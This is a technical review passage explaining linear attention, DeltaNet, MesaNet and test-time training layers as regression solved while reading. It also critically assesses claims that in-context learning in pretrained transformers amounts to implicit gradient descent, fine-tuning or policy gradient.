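Wang and colleagues call this test-time regression because the layer fits a new m to each text it reads, even after training. The designer chooses the weights γᵢ, the class of functions m can come from, and the solver.

| Layer | Weights γᵢ | Functions m | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear maps | One gradient step from zero on all pairs |
| Gated linear attention, Mamba-2 | Smaller for older pairs | Linear maps | One gradient step from zero on all pairs |
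| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear maps | One gradient step per token, on the newest pair |
| Test-time training layers | Equal | Small neural networks | Gradient steps on each token or group of tokens |
| Mesa-layer | Equal | Linear maps | Exact solution |
| Softmax attention | Larger for keys similar to q | Constants | Exact solution |

For linear maps and equal weights, the exact solution is

W = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

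provided the keys span every direction. Linear attention keeps the first factor and drops the second. We can call this a crude approximation to the exact solution or a single gradient step without a preconditioner, so the scheme doesn't give each layer a unique description. The dropped factor also limits the size of the output. Without it the output can keep growing as the text gets longer, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues interpret the normalisation that some designs add after linear attention as a partial substitute.

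Gated linear attention shrinks the old matrix before adding the new pair:

W ← γW + v kᵀ

With γ between 0 and 1, each pair's contribution shrinks with every token that follows it. The result is still one gradient step from zero, but on a loss that gives older pairs less weight.

The scheme can also generate new layers. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single linear map with a mixture of several. In an essay that compares Harry Styles with Harry Potter, the right value for "Harry" depends on the paragraph, and a mixture can use different maps for the two Harrys. For each entry of the value, the layer mostly updates the maps that predicted that entry best. Lee and colleagues report that this narrows the gap to softmax attention while keeping a memory of fixed size.

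### One update of the delta rule

DeltaNet's solver takes one gradient step for each new token. It starts from the matrix that the previous token left behind and uses only the newest pair:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Schlag and colleagues replaced linear attention's update with this one, the delta rule. The layer computes the step size β, which is between 0 and 1, from the token. Linear attention adds v kᵀ regardless of what the memory already contains, while the delta rule first subtracts the memory's current output for k, Wk, from v.

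Suppose W starts at (0, 0) and the layer reads the earlier pairs ((1, 0), 2) and ((1, 1), 3) in order. With β = 1, the first update changes W to (2, 0). This predicts 2 for the second input, whose target is 3, so the error is 1. With β = ½, the second update adds ½·1·(1, 1), and W becomes (2.5, 0.5).

| | Linear attention | Delta rule | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| W after both pairs | (5, 3) | (2.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) |
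| Answer for (1, 0), whose label is 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Answer for (1, 1), whose label is 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction for the query | 11 | 3.5 | 4 |

(Linear attention predicts 11 here, not 5.5 as before, because the step size is now 1 without division by the number of pairs.)

The update multiplies the error on the newest pair by 1 − β‖k‖², which is zero here. As *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out, it can also disturb the answers for earlier pairs whose keys aren't at right angles to the new one. That is why the answer for (1, 0) moved from 2 to 2.5. Reading both pairs a second time would bring the prediction for the query to 3.75, and further readings would bring it closer to 4, but a language model normally reads its text once.

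A memory that fits all the pairs more closely isn't always more useful. If (1, 0) later appears with a new label, 5, the delta rule with β = 1 returns 5 for that input. Least squares returns 3.5, the average of the old and new labels, and linear attention returns 10.

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) simulated this kind of replacement with 128-dimensional keys, writing an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same key. The score was the output's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. With β = 1, the delta rule scored 1.00 without noise, 0.74 with moderate noise and 0.13 with heavy noise. Linear attention scored about zero at every noise level. When β is small, the number of repetitions the delta rule needs to replace a value is roughly proportional to 1/β.

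### A small network as the memory

Test-time training (TTT) layers replace the matrix W with a small neural network f, whose weights are the layer's fast weights. When a token arrives, the layer computes the gradient of a loss that compares f(k) with v, updates the weights, and passes q through the updated network. If f is a single linear map and the loss is the squared error, the layer is equivalent to DeltaNet.

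Ordinary training forms an outer loop around these updates. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes this loop in LaCT, a TTT design that processes text in large chunks. The fast weights return to a learned starting point before each new sequence. Training backpropagates the model's prediction error through the inner updates to adjust that starting point and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The outer loss has no term for how well f fits the values, so training may or may not find keys and values for which a good fit is useful.

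The inner loss also differs between designs. The early versions TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP use a squared error. LaCT and the image model ViTTT use −v·f(k), the alternative loss from which one can also derive linear attention. Hu notes that TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP compute all gradients within a group of tokens from the weights at the start of the group. With groups of 16 tokens, as in Hu's tests, a token's update can correct for earlier groups but not for other tokens in its own group.

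### Solving for the best map at every token

For every token, the mesa-layer solves directly for the linear map that best fits all the pairs so far, rather than fitting it gradually, and outputs that map's prediction. The idea came from an attempt to reverse-engineer trained transformers. The original layer updated the exact solution one token at a time, which left parallel hardware mostly idle. At 400 million weights, it trained about ten times more slowly, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points worse because it couldn't learn to forget old tokens.

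The newer version by von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, minimises

½ Σᵢ ζᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + ½ tr(WΛWᵀ)

where the weights ζᵢ shrink as pairs get older. The second term is a ridge penalty, and Λ is a diagonal matrix that can penalise some entries of the keys more than others. The layer doesn't have to keep the old pairs, because two running sums contain everything the solution needs:

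G ← γG + β v kᵀ

H ← γH + β k kᵀ

Here γ controls how much the layer forgets and β how strongly it writes the new pair. The output is

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

G is the memory of gated linear attention, and MesaNet applies it to a corrected query, q\* = (H + Λ)⁻¹q. In the example, with no forgetting and a negligible penalty, G is (5, 3) and the corrected query is (−1, 3). The output is −5 + 9 = 4, which is the least-squares prediction.

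The layer finds q\* with conjugate gradient, starting from q, so with no steps it computes gated linear attention. In the example, no steps give 11, one step gives 3.8 and two steps give 4. The main work in each step is multiplying by H, an operation with the same form as linear attention, so the layer can reuse existing fast parallel code. But most of the experiments use 30 steps, which need roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as linear attention.

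### MesaNet against softmax attention

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and changed only the layer that moves information between tokens. Some of the results for DeltaNet, MesaNet and a standard transformer were:

| Test | DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Lambada (short passages) | 27.08 | 26.78 | 27.16 |
| Perplexity on GovReport (long reports) | 10.02 | 9.80 | 9.69 |
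| Perplexity on Qasper (research papers) | 13.44 | 13.13 | 12.86 |
| Reasoning that needs distant context | 43.9% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Recall of facts from the prompt | 40.5% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words, after 100 examples | 7.9% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

Averaged over six text collections, MesaNet had a perplexity of 13.79, about the same as the transformer, and DeltaNet had 14.05. But MesaNet predicted better than the transformer from the start of a text until somewhere past the 512th token, and worse after that.

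The gap in recall is much larger than any gap in perplexity. Softmax attention keeps every key and value, whereas MesaNet compresses them into two matrices of fixed size. An exact solution to the regression can't recover what this compression loses. Still, MesaNet recalled slightly more than a transformer limited to the last 1,024 tokens, which scored 40.8%.

Many common reasoning tests don't measure memory. On a group of these, a transformer that could attend to only four tokens scored 49.6%, compared with 51.6% for the full transformer.

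Von Oswald and colleagues also varied the number of solver steps in a trained MesaNet. Cutting the number uniformly made predictions worse, especially late in the text, where some heads need more steps. When the solver instead stopped at a set accuracy, it used about nine steps on average, and the model predicted as well as with 30. The accuracy of the solution therefore matters more than the number of steps. But the rest of the network had learned to use accurate solutions, so these results don't show that a model trained with rougher ones would do worse.

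### Turning the inner loss upside down

If a TTT layer works by storing pairs and looking them up, fitting those pairs better should improve its predictions, or at least not harm them. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this with LaCT and ViTTT in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They first gave trained LaCT models more inner gradient steps per update. This lowered the inner loss but worsened performance in both language modelling and view synthesis, where the model predicts how a scene looks from a new viewpoint.

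They then trained models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that every update raised the inner loss. In another experiment, they passed the key through the updated network instead of the query.

| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis, signal-to-noise in dB (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
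| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues measured the 760-million-weight language model's perplexity on 32,000-token stretches of books. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs. If the layers depended on fitting the values, gradient ascent should have made the model much worse.

Queries and keys also formed separate clusters in a plot of the view-synthesis model's vectors. The inner network therefore receives queries quite unlike the keys it was fitted to, which would work poorly if it were looking things up.

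### Linear attention with learned values

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theorem that covers any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias. Write f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for the layers before the last. By the chain rule, one gradient step adds gφ(k)ᵀ to W, where g is −η times the derivative of the loss with respect to f(k). After several tokens, the output is

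W₀φ(q) + Σᵢ gᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(q))

This is linear attention with φ(kᵢ) as keys, gᵢ as values and φ(q) as the query, plus a term from the starting weights. It is also Irie and colleagues' dual form, applied to the inner network. If the layers in φ also change, each key uses φ as it was when its token arrived, and the query uses the newest version. Momentum in the inner loop only rescales the values.

For the loss −v·f(k), the derivative is −v, so gᵢ = ηvᵢ. Gradient ascent changes this to −ηvᵢ. But the layer computes vᵢ from the token with a learned matrix, and reversing that matrix's sign during training recovers exactly the original layer. Hu proves that one can also keep vᵢ unchanged and reverse the signs of both the initial W and the matrix that reads the output. Layers using ascent and descent can therefore represent the same functions, so we should expect them to perform about equally well.

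The query experiment has a similar explanation. When keys replace queries, the layer still weights earlier values by how similar their keys are to the current key, which is a usable form of attention. Liu and colleagues add that φ changes between writing and reading, so the same key can serve two different roles. They attribute the harm from extra steps to a mismatch with training, in which the other weights adapted to a layer that took fewer steps.

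If the layer is a form of linear attention, many of its components should be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues simplified LaCT step by step. Updating only the last layer of the inner network improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. They then removed weight normalisation, the inner network's hidden layer, the separate step size for each token, and momentum, and perplexity was still 15.97. Finally, they removed a step that orthogonalises the gradient, giving all its directions equal size. This left standard linear attention, with a perplexity of 16.80.

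Orthogonalisation, the component that mattered most for language, fits the theorem least well. Orthogonalising a sum of pairs generally gives a different result from orthogonalising each pair and adding the results, so the output isn't an ordinary sum over tokens. Linear attention is therefore a good approximation of LaCT as released, but not an exact equivalent.

### Storage and retrieval, or just a gradient step

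These experiments refute the usual account of LaCT and ViTTT, in which the fast weights store key–value pairs by learning to map k to v, so that a similar query retrieves v. The layer works just as well with gradient ascent, which pushes f(k) away from v.

They do not refute the claim that the update is a gradient step. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes that it is one, and linear attention is itself a gradient step on least squares. The mistake was to infer the update's purpose from the loss its designers used to derive it.

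Hu points out that equal performance after retraining doesn't rule out memory in a looser sense, because the ascent model may do the same computation with its signs reversed. For example, it could store −v while the rest of the network has learned to use −v in place of v.

The other evidence has weaknesses too. A lower value of −v·f(k) can also mean that f(k) has overshot v, so the experiment with extra steps doesn't show that more accurate storage is harmful. Hu found that the ascent option in the released ViTTT code switches only one of the layer's two branches from descent to ascent.

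### Layers that correct their own errors

The theorem formally covers DeltaNet, but the argument about signs doesn't. With a squared error, gᵢ is proportional to vᵢ − Wkᵢ, which includes the memory's own prediction. Gradient ascent gives

W ← W − β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Reversing the sign of v repairs the part that writes the new value. The other part now adds the memory's old answer when it should remove it, and no change to v can repair that. For keys of length one, each update multiplies the error on its pair by 1 + β, where descent would multiply it by 1 − β. (If the keys can have any length, training could make them very short and the values very long. The faulty part would then become negligible and DeltaNet would turn into linear attention.)

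Hu trained a small eight-class classifier with a squared inner loss and fixed-length keys, three times with inner updates that descended the loss and three times with updates that ascended it. Descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%. The direction of the update mattered here, although the ascent model still learned a good deal. This was one small artificial task with one set of training settings, so the result doesn't show how large the difference would be in a language model.

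For larger models, Hu had to use already trained TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP language models. These normalise the inner prediction before comparing it with its target. Normalisation fixes the prediction's length, so at the start of training the squared error depends on the fast weights only through the dot product of prediction and target, much as in LaCT. Error correction in the usual sense can appear only after training has made the normalisation's scales uneven. In the trained models, the part of the gradient that came from the prediction averaged 25% to 32% of the whole gradient's length.

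Removing this part raised the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-weight TTT-Linear model on *War and Peace* from 11.34 to 11.68. Freezing the fast weights raised it to 50.56. Reversing the sign of the updates raised it to 1,530, but this doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because the other weights weren't retrained to adapt to the change. The model needs its inner updates, but on this text it gains little from subtracting its own predictions. Hu cautions that the remaining gradient still depends on the fast weights and might correct errors in other ways. One novel is also a weak test, because it may rarely require the model to replace an old fact with a new one.

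DeltaNet itself provides better evidence that the fit matters. *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a diagonal preconditioner that adjusts the step size for each entry of the key as the layer reads. With 340 million weights, the new model scored 32% higher than DeltaNet on recall from the prompt, and a measure of the error remaining after each write fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Both models were trained with their own update rule, so a mismatch with training can't explain the difference. With 1.3 billion weights, the remaining error fell further, from 0.43 to 0.27, but perplexity and general benchmark scores stayed about the same. A more accurate memory seems to help with recall but make little difference to ordinary text prediction.

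Extra inner steps can help on recall tasks as well. *GradMem* (2026) describes models that write their context into a memory by gradient descent and must then retrieve values by their keys. Some became more accurate when they took more steps than in training, and accuracy closely followed the inner loss.

MesaNet has no ascent version to test, because a squared error has no maximum. Replacing queries with keys would be a more informative experiment. When a text has fewer tokens than a key has entries, the best linear map can usually fit every key-value pair almost exactly. Given the newest key, it would return little more than the newest value, so the layer would pass on almost nothing from the context. The same happens in DeltaNet when β is 1 and keys have length one. The replacement should therefore harm both layers far more than it harmed LaCT, if they work as designed. Liu and colleagues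 tested neither layer.

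## Context as a weight change, and tests on pretrained language models

Most of the optimisation readings so far need particular weights, tied matrices or a purpose-built layer. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) give one that applies to almost any transformer block. They rewrite the effect of a prompt as a change to the MLP's weights, then describe this change as gradient descent. The rewriting is exact, but calling the weight change gradient descent adds little. Testing whether pretrained language models learn from prompts in this way requires comparing them with models trained on the same examples, and the results of such comparisons are disputed.

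### The rank-one identity

Let a be the vector that attention passes to the MLP when the query token stands alone, and a + Δa the vector it passes when a context comes first. If W is the MLP's first matrix, the context changes the inputs of the hidden units from Wa to W(a + Δa). We want a weight change ΔW that produces the same inputs from a alone:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + Δa)

The term Wa cancels, which leaves ΔW a = WΔa. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

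ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖²

Multiplying this matrix by a gives WΔa, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². Any other solution adds a matrix that sends a to zero, which increases the sum of the squared entries. The matrix has rank one, since every row is a multiple of aᵀ. The rest of the MLP receives the same inputs as before, so its output is the same. This requires only that a isn't zero.

Suppose a hidden unit has weights (2, 1), a is (1, 1), and the context adds Δa = (1, 0). The unit's input is 3 without the context and 5 with it. The formula gives ΔW = (1, 1), so the new weights are (3, 2), and applying them to a alone also gives 5.

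A block with a residual connection also adds the attention output directly to the result, bypassing the MLP. To reproduce this part, Dherin and colleagues add Δa to the MLP's output bias, a constant vector that the MLP adds at the end. But if we can change biases, we don't need ΔW, because adding Δa as a bias at the end of the attention layer would supply it to both the MLP and the residual connection. We would hardly call that learning, since the bias would just store Δa.

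The derivation uses no property of attention, so it also covers recurrent networks. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. An untrained transformer therefore has an exact weight change for every prompt, even though it learns nothing useful from the prompt.

They also note that Meng and colleagues (2022) edited facts in a language model by making rank-one changes to its MLP matrices, and suggest that such edits act on the same mechanism as prompts. But the smallest matrix that maps one given vector to another always has rank one, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

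### A new weight change for every query

ΔW depends on the query because a and Δa do. Suppose another query gives a = (1, −1), and the context adds (0, 2). The hidden unit's input should rise from 1 to 3, but the weights (3, 2) from the first query still give 1. The weight change for this query is (1, −1).

Fine-tuning, by contrast, has to find one weight change that also works for later inputs. In the example, (2, 0) happens to work for both queries. In general, one matrix can produce the required outputs for as many linearly independent queries as there are entries in a. With more queries, it can usually only approximate those outputs.

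Dherin and colleagues calculated such a compromise for a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They found the exact weight changes for up to 100 queries and fitted a single matrix to them by least squares. As the number of queries grew, the matrix came to work almost as well on 100 new queries as on those in the fit. This test is more informative than the identity because it could have failed, but it was easy because the regression inputs had only two dimensions.

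### Extensions to deeper and newer models

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every token position, to later blocks and to blocks that normalise the MLP's input. In each case the weight change is W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖², where f is the full MLP input without the context and g is the full input with it.

In later blocks, the token vector already carries information from the context. Removing the context from a whole model therefore requires changing the weights in every block, starting with the first, so that each block receives the same token vector as in the original run. Dherin and colleagues did this for a ten-layer regression transformer, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour tested their version on a five-layer regression model and left tests on language models for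 future work.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) tests language models. Many of these models have no biases, so other parameters have to account for Δa. In a gated MLP, both input matrices also need a rank-one change.

| Block | Where the residual part of the change goes |
|---|---|
| Original transformer | Output bias of the MLP |
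| Llama, Falcon | Output matrix of the MLP (a rank-one change) |
| Gemma | Learned scales that multiply the normalised MLP output |
| Mixtral, which chooses among several MLPs | Output weights of each active MLP |
| GPT-J, where attention and MLP run side by side | Output weights of the MLP, which absorb the whole effect |

The method can fail if a block normalises its MLP output and has no adjustable scales afterwards. The normalisation then limits the length of the output, and Δa can be too large for the output to absorb.

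Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. With 32-bit numbers, the modified model always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. With less precise 16-bit numbers, agreement fell to 87.5% because the formula divides by very small numbers, but a more stable version restored it to 100%. The method also worked on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the prompt, and on Falcon-7B.

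To find the weight changes, the algorithm first runs the model with the full context and records the output of every block. It then solves for weights that reproduce these outputs, and repeats the whole procedure for every new token. The tests therefore confirm the algebra and its numerical accuracy but can't show how the model learns. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm. They also note that changing the last layer alone could in theory absorb the whole context, though this is numerically unstable in practice. Where the "learning" takes place therefore depends partly on which layers one chooses to change.

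### A loss for any sequence of changes

To get from the identity to gradient descent, Dherin and colleagues add the context tokens one at a time. Each new token changes the equivalent weights from Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ. They compare this to online gradient descent, which takes a step after each training example. With step size h = 1/‖a‖², the loss for step i is

Lᵢ(W) = −tr(GᵢᵀW)/h

where the trace adds up the products of corresponding entries of Gᵢ and W. The gradient is −Gᵢ/h, so a step of size h changes the weights by exactly Gᵢ.

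This works for any sequence. For example, the daily temperature in London descends a loss of this kind if we define each day's loss as the temperature multiplied by minus the change from that day to the next. We have to know the step before we can write down the loss. The loss has no minimum unless the step is zero, and it generally changes at every step.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates has this form. They think the interesting part is Gᵢ, which measures how much token i + 1 changes the attention output. This is reasonable to measure, but we can do so without mentioning gradient descent. Goldwaser and colleagues derive similar losses for Llama and Gemma and conclude that the weight changes are "not merely algebraic rearrangements". The losses can't support this conclusion, because they exist for every sequence of changes.

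A real regression loss appears only in a special case. Dherin and colleagues use linear attention with suitable weights, replace the MLP with a single linear layer that reads out the prediction, and recover one gradient step on least squares. This is essentially the layer whose weights von Oswald and colleagues set by hand, and the least-squares loss comes from the choice of weights rather than from the identity.

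Dherin and colleagues also compared the implicit weight changes with those produced by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the first MLP matrix of a one-layer transformer, already trained on regression, on the context pairs, one pair at a time. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss in much the same way as adding the pairs to the prompt, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions. This comparison is better evidence than the identity, but it comes from a small model trained for the task.

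In another experiment, they found that the implicit changes shrink towards zero as the context grows if the block uses attention, but not if it uses a recurrent network. They think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, softmax attention computes an average, and adding one token to an average over N tokens typically changes it by about 1/N. An untrained attention layer should therefore show the same decay, and would be a useful control.

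### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023), Dai and colleagues had already made the bolder claim that in-context learning in language models is implicit fine-tuning. Their argument used the dual form, which expresses a trained linear layer as attention over its training examples. According to Dherin and colleagues, the formal analysis covers linear attention, while the experiments used large GPT models on language tasks.

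For linear attention, the algebra takes one line. If we separate the worked examples in the prompt from the other tokens, the output is

(Σ_other vᵢkᵢᵀ + Σ_examples vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The second sum acts like a change to the weight matrix in the first. Unlike Dherin and colleagues' ΔW, this change doesn't depend on q. But like ΔW, it exists even when the weights are random. Also, the values in the dual form of a trained layer are error signals, whereas the values in the second sum are whatever the value matrix produces. Calling the sum fine-tuning therefore requires evidence that it resembles what fine-tuning on the same examples would do.

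Any such comparison should include an untrained model, because a similarity measure that gives it a high score is not measuring learning. Layer order is also a problem. In fine-tuning, the error at the output passes back through the network, so the change to the first layer depends on all the layers above it. In a forward pass, the first layer processes the examples before those layers have run, so it can't make the same change unless it predicts the error. Deutch and colleagues address both problems in *In-context learning and gradient descent revisited* (2024). The regression layer of von Oswald and colleagues avoids the layer-order problem because it computes its errors from labels stored in the tokens.

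### Prompting and fine-tuning LLaMa-7B

Shen and colleagues made the comparison using LLaMa-7B. They took one to eight examples from four text-classification datasets and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 200 passes, computing the loss only on the labels. They fine-tuned either the whole model or just the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where they guessed an implicit model might be. They compared accuracy, the ten most likely next tokens, and those tokens' probabilities.

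Prompting was usually more accurate than fine-tuning, and its accuracy rose faster with the number of examples. The most likely tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning needed many more examples to reach an accuracy comparable to prompting:

| Dataset | Task | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
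|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topic of a news item | 42% | 69% |
| CB | Whether a text supports a claim | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a film review | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 36% | 65% |

RTE has two classes, so 36% is worse than guessing. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the label was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, and the fine-tuned model presumably often answered with a word that wasn't a label. Part of the gap may therefore come from the format of the answers.

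The comparison of likely tokens has a more serious weakness. Shen and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, and most pairs had little overlap in their likely tokens. Versions of gradient descent therefore often differ from each other by this measure, so a mismatch between prompting and one version doesn't rule out a match with another. With a single example, there was a fine-tuned version with almost the same accuracy as prompting on each dataset, but the version differed between datasets.

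They also compare LLaMa's weights with those of von Oswald and colleagues' construction. At LLaMa's token width, the hand-set key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMa's are much denser. But if we rotate the token space and adjust the hand-set matrices to match, they have hardly any zeros and the layer still takes the same gradient step, so we can learn little about the algorithm from the number of zeros.

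GPT-J's in-context accuracy hardly changed between training steps 310,000 and 380,000, although its weights kept changing. Shen and colleagues conclude that a proof for one choice of weights is not enough. This objection is fair, but many different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm.

Their main objection is that evidence from models trained on regression prompts doesn't carry over to models trained on text, and this objection doesn't depend on any of these measurements.

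### The order of the examples

Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the gradients of all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMa-7B with eight AGNews examples in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more across these orders than when they fine-tuned the model on the examples in different orders, whether with plain gradient descent or optimisers that process a few examples at a time. They found the same with GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

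This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but a causal mask can make even a hand-set gradient layer sensitive to order. In the earlier example, two such layers with a causal mask predicted 4.5 for the query. Swapping the two context pairs changes the prediction to 5.25.

Online gradient descent also depends on the order of the examples, especially if it uses each one only once. Shen and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes, and the effect of order faded as training went on. A single pass would have been a better comparison, because a model reads each example in a prompt only once.

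### Identifying a task or learning one

A model that continues the French word list with "dog" is probably recognising a task, because regression on the first two pairs could not produce that answer. According to Dherin and colleagues, Reynolds and McDonell raised this as a general objection in 2021, arguing that examples help a model retrieve abilities it already has.

Min and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this when they replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and accuracy fell surprisingly little. If the model fitted a regression from W = 0, its prediction would be a sum of random labels, and accuracy should fall to chance. But Dherin and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models do learn from switched labels. Raventós and colleagues link true in-context learning to the diversity of the training data. The balance between recognising a task and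 learning one seems to depend on the model.

Shen and colleagues think recognition may explain why LLaMa-7B needs so few examples in the prompt when fine-tuning needs hundreds. They also mention that instructions such as "think step by step" can improve a model's answers, even though such a prompt contains no labelled pairs for a regression to fit.

Recognition could still involve gradient descent. Fine-tuning on a few translated words might push a model towards translating words outside the examples. The implicit model's starting weights, W₀, would then already contain most of the answer, so the gradient step would explain only how the model selects the task. Most of what we want to understand would be in W₀.

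### Learning from scored examples

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain several scored answers to the same question and ask for a better one. There is no correct label to fit, so they compare the model with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes each sampled answer more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below a baseline, such as the average.

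In their construction, each token contains an answer vector yᵢ and its score rᵢ. The keys and queries read only the scores, and the values read only the answers. Linear attention then changes the hidden state h to

h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

To compare this with REINFORCE, suppose the probability of an answer y is proportional to exp(h·y). The gradient of log P(yᵢ) with respect to h is yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ is the average answer vector under the model's current probabilities. If r̄ is the average score, the REINFORCE step is

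(η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = (η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)yᵢ

The ȳ term disappears because the centred scores sum to zero. So if each token contains the centred score instead of the raw one, attention computes this step exactly.

The experiments used raw scores rather than centred ones. For two answers with scores of 61 and 78, the centred scores are −8.5 and 8.5, so REINFORCE moves h away from the first answer and towards the second. With raw scores, linear attention moves h towards both, only slightly more towards the second. A softmax head can't give negative weights, so it would need another head or a negative value to move h away from a bad answer.

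Kaneko and Baldwin state most of these limits themselves. They call the correspondence a structural analogy that is exact only for centred scores and an output layer that leaves the answer vectors unchanged. Their proof covers one layer of linear attention, and they do not claim that pretrained models use these weights. They also prove a limit on how much one such update can shift the output probabilities, but note that this doesn't guarantee improvement over repeated rounds.

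The experiments used five open models on prompt-writing tasks, where each output is a prompt scored by how well it works for reading comprehension (DROP) or school mathematics (GSM8K). Each context contained eight scored outputs. The table gives rank correlations between an output's score and either the change in its log-probability or the attention it received, averaged over all layers and heads.

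| Model | Log-probability, DROP | Log-probability, GSM8K | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The effect is larger in larger models. When Kaneko and Baldwin erased the vectors at the score tokens, the correlation with log-probability fell most in late layers, where attention also followed the scores most closely. This suggests that the models use the scores.

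In a control, shuffling the scores brought the correlations close to zero. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that the numerical scores matter, not the quality of the outputs. This follows if they correlated the changes with the original scores, but they don't specify which scores they used in the main text. If they used the shuffled scores shown in the prompt, the result would count against their theory, because the model has no information that the scores were shuffled.

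The most direct test compared the prompt's effect with one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. The changes in log-probability had a cosine similarity above 0.45 for every model and task. However, REINFORCE favours high-scoring outputs by design, and so would a model that follows the instruction to aim for a higher score. Cosine similarity is also positive whenever both methods make most of the outputs more likely, which is plausible for the prompt because it contains those outputs. Evidence for REINFORCE in particular would require a comparison with another method that favours high scores, such as fine-tuning on only the best output.

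The changes also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N when the number of scored outputs, N, grew from 2 to 32, as the construction predicts. But any attention that spreads its weight over N examples would tend to show the same pattern.

### Model sizes

These studies cover models from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, but they did not all test the same thing.

| Study | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
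| Shen and colleagues | GPT2-XL (1.5B), GPT-Neo (2.7B), GPT-J (6B), LLaMa-7B | Prompting and fine-tuning |
| Goldwaser and colleagues | Gemma 3 (1B and 4B), Falcon-7B | Prompting and calculated weight changes |
| Kaneko and Baldwin | Five open models from 4B to 70B | Prompting and one REINFORCE step |

Shen and colleagues found about the same gap between prompting and fine-tuning in models from GPT2-XL to LLaMa-7B. Kaneko and Baldwin also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 through their public interfaces. The outputs of all eight models improved over ten rounds of scored examples, but Kaneko and Baldwin could not compare the three commercial models with a gradient step because they had no access to the weights.

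## What an optimisation reading tells an interpreter

Someone interpreting a trained network tries to find the algorithm its weights carry out. In an optimisation reading, that algorithm is a step toward minimising a particular loss. Every possible layer fits this description for some choice of loss, so a reading is informative only if it rules out some layers.

### A loss for every update

Suppose a layer adds the vector u to the token vector x. If we hold u fixed and define the loss −u·x, its gradient with respect to x is −u, and one gradient descent step of size 1 gives x + u. The layer therefore takes an exact gradient step on this loss whatever u is, even if the layer's weights are random or it makes the model's predictions worse.

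For any layer with input x and output t, a gradient step of size 1 on ½‖x − t‖², with t held fixed, goes from x to t. That is the minimum of this loss, so it doesn't help to require that the loss have a minimum. As with the losses for weight changes, we have to run the layer before we can write down the loss, so we learn nothing new about the layer from it.

The obvious remedy is to name the loss in advance. The loss can depend on the prompt, as least squares does, but the rule for constructing it must be the same for every input. This rules out the update (−x₂, x₁), because no single energy produces it at every x, and it rules out most attention heads for the same reason.

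We should also measure the loss, since a step that is too long raises it. Some layers built around an inner loss work equally well when their updates are designed to raise that loss.

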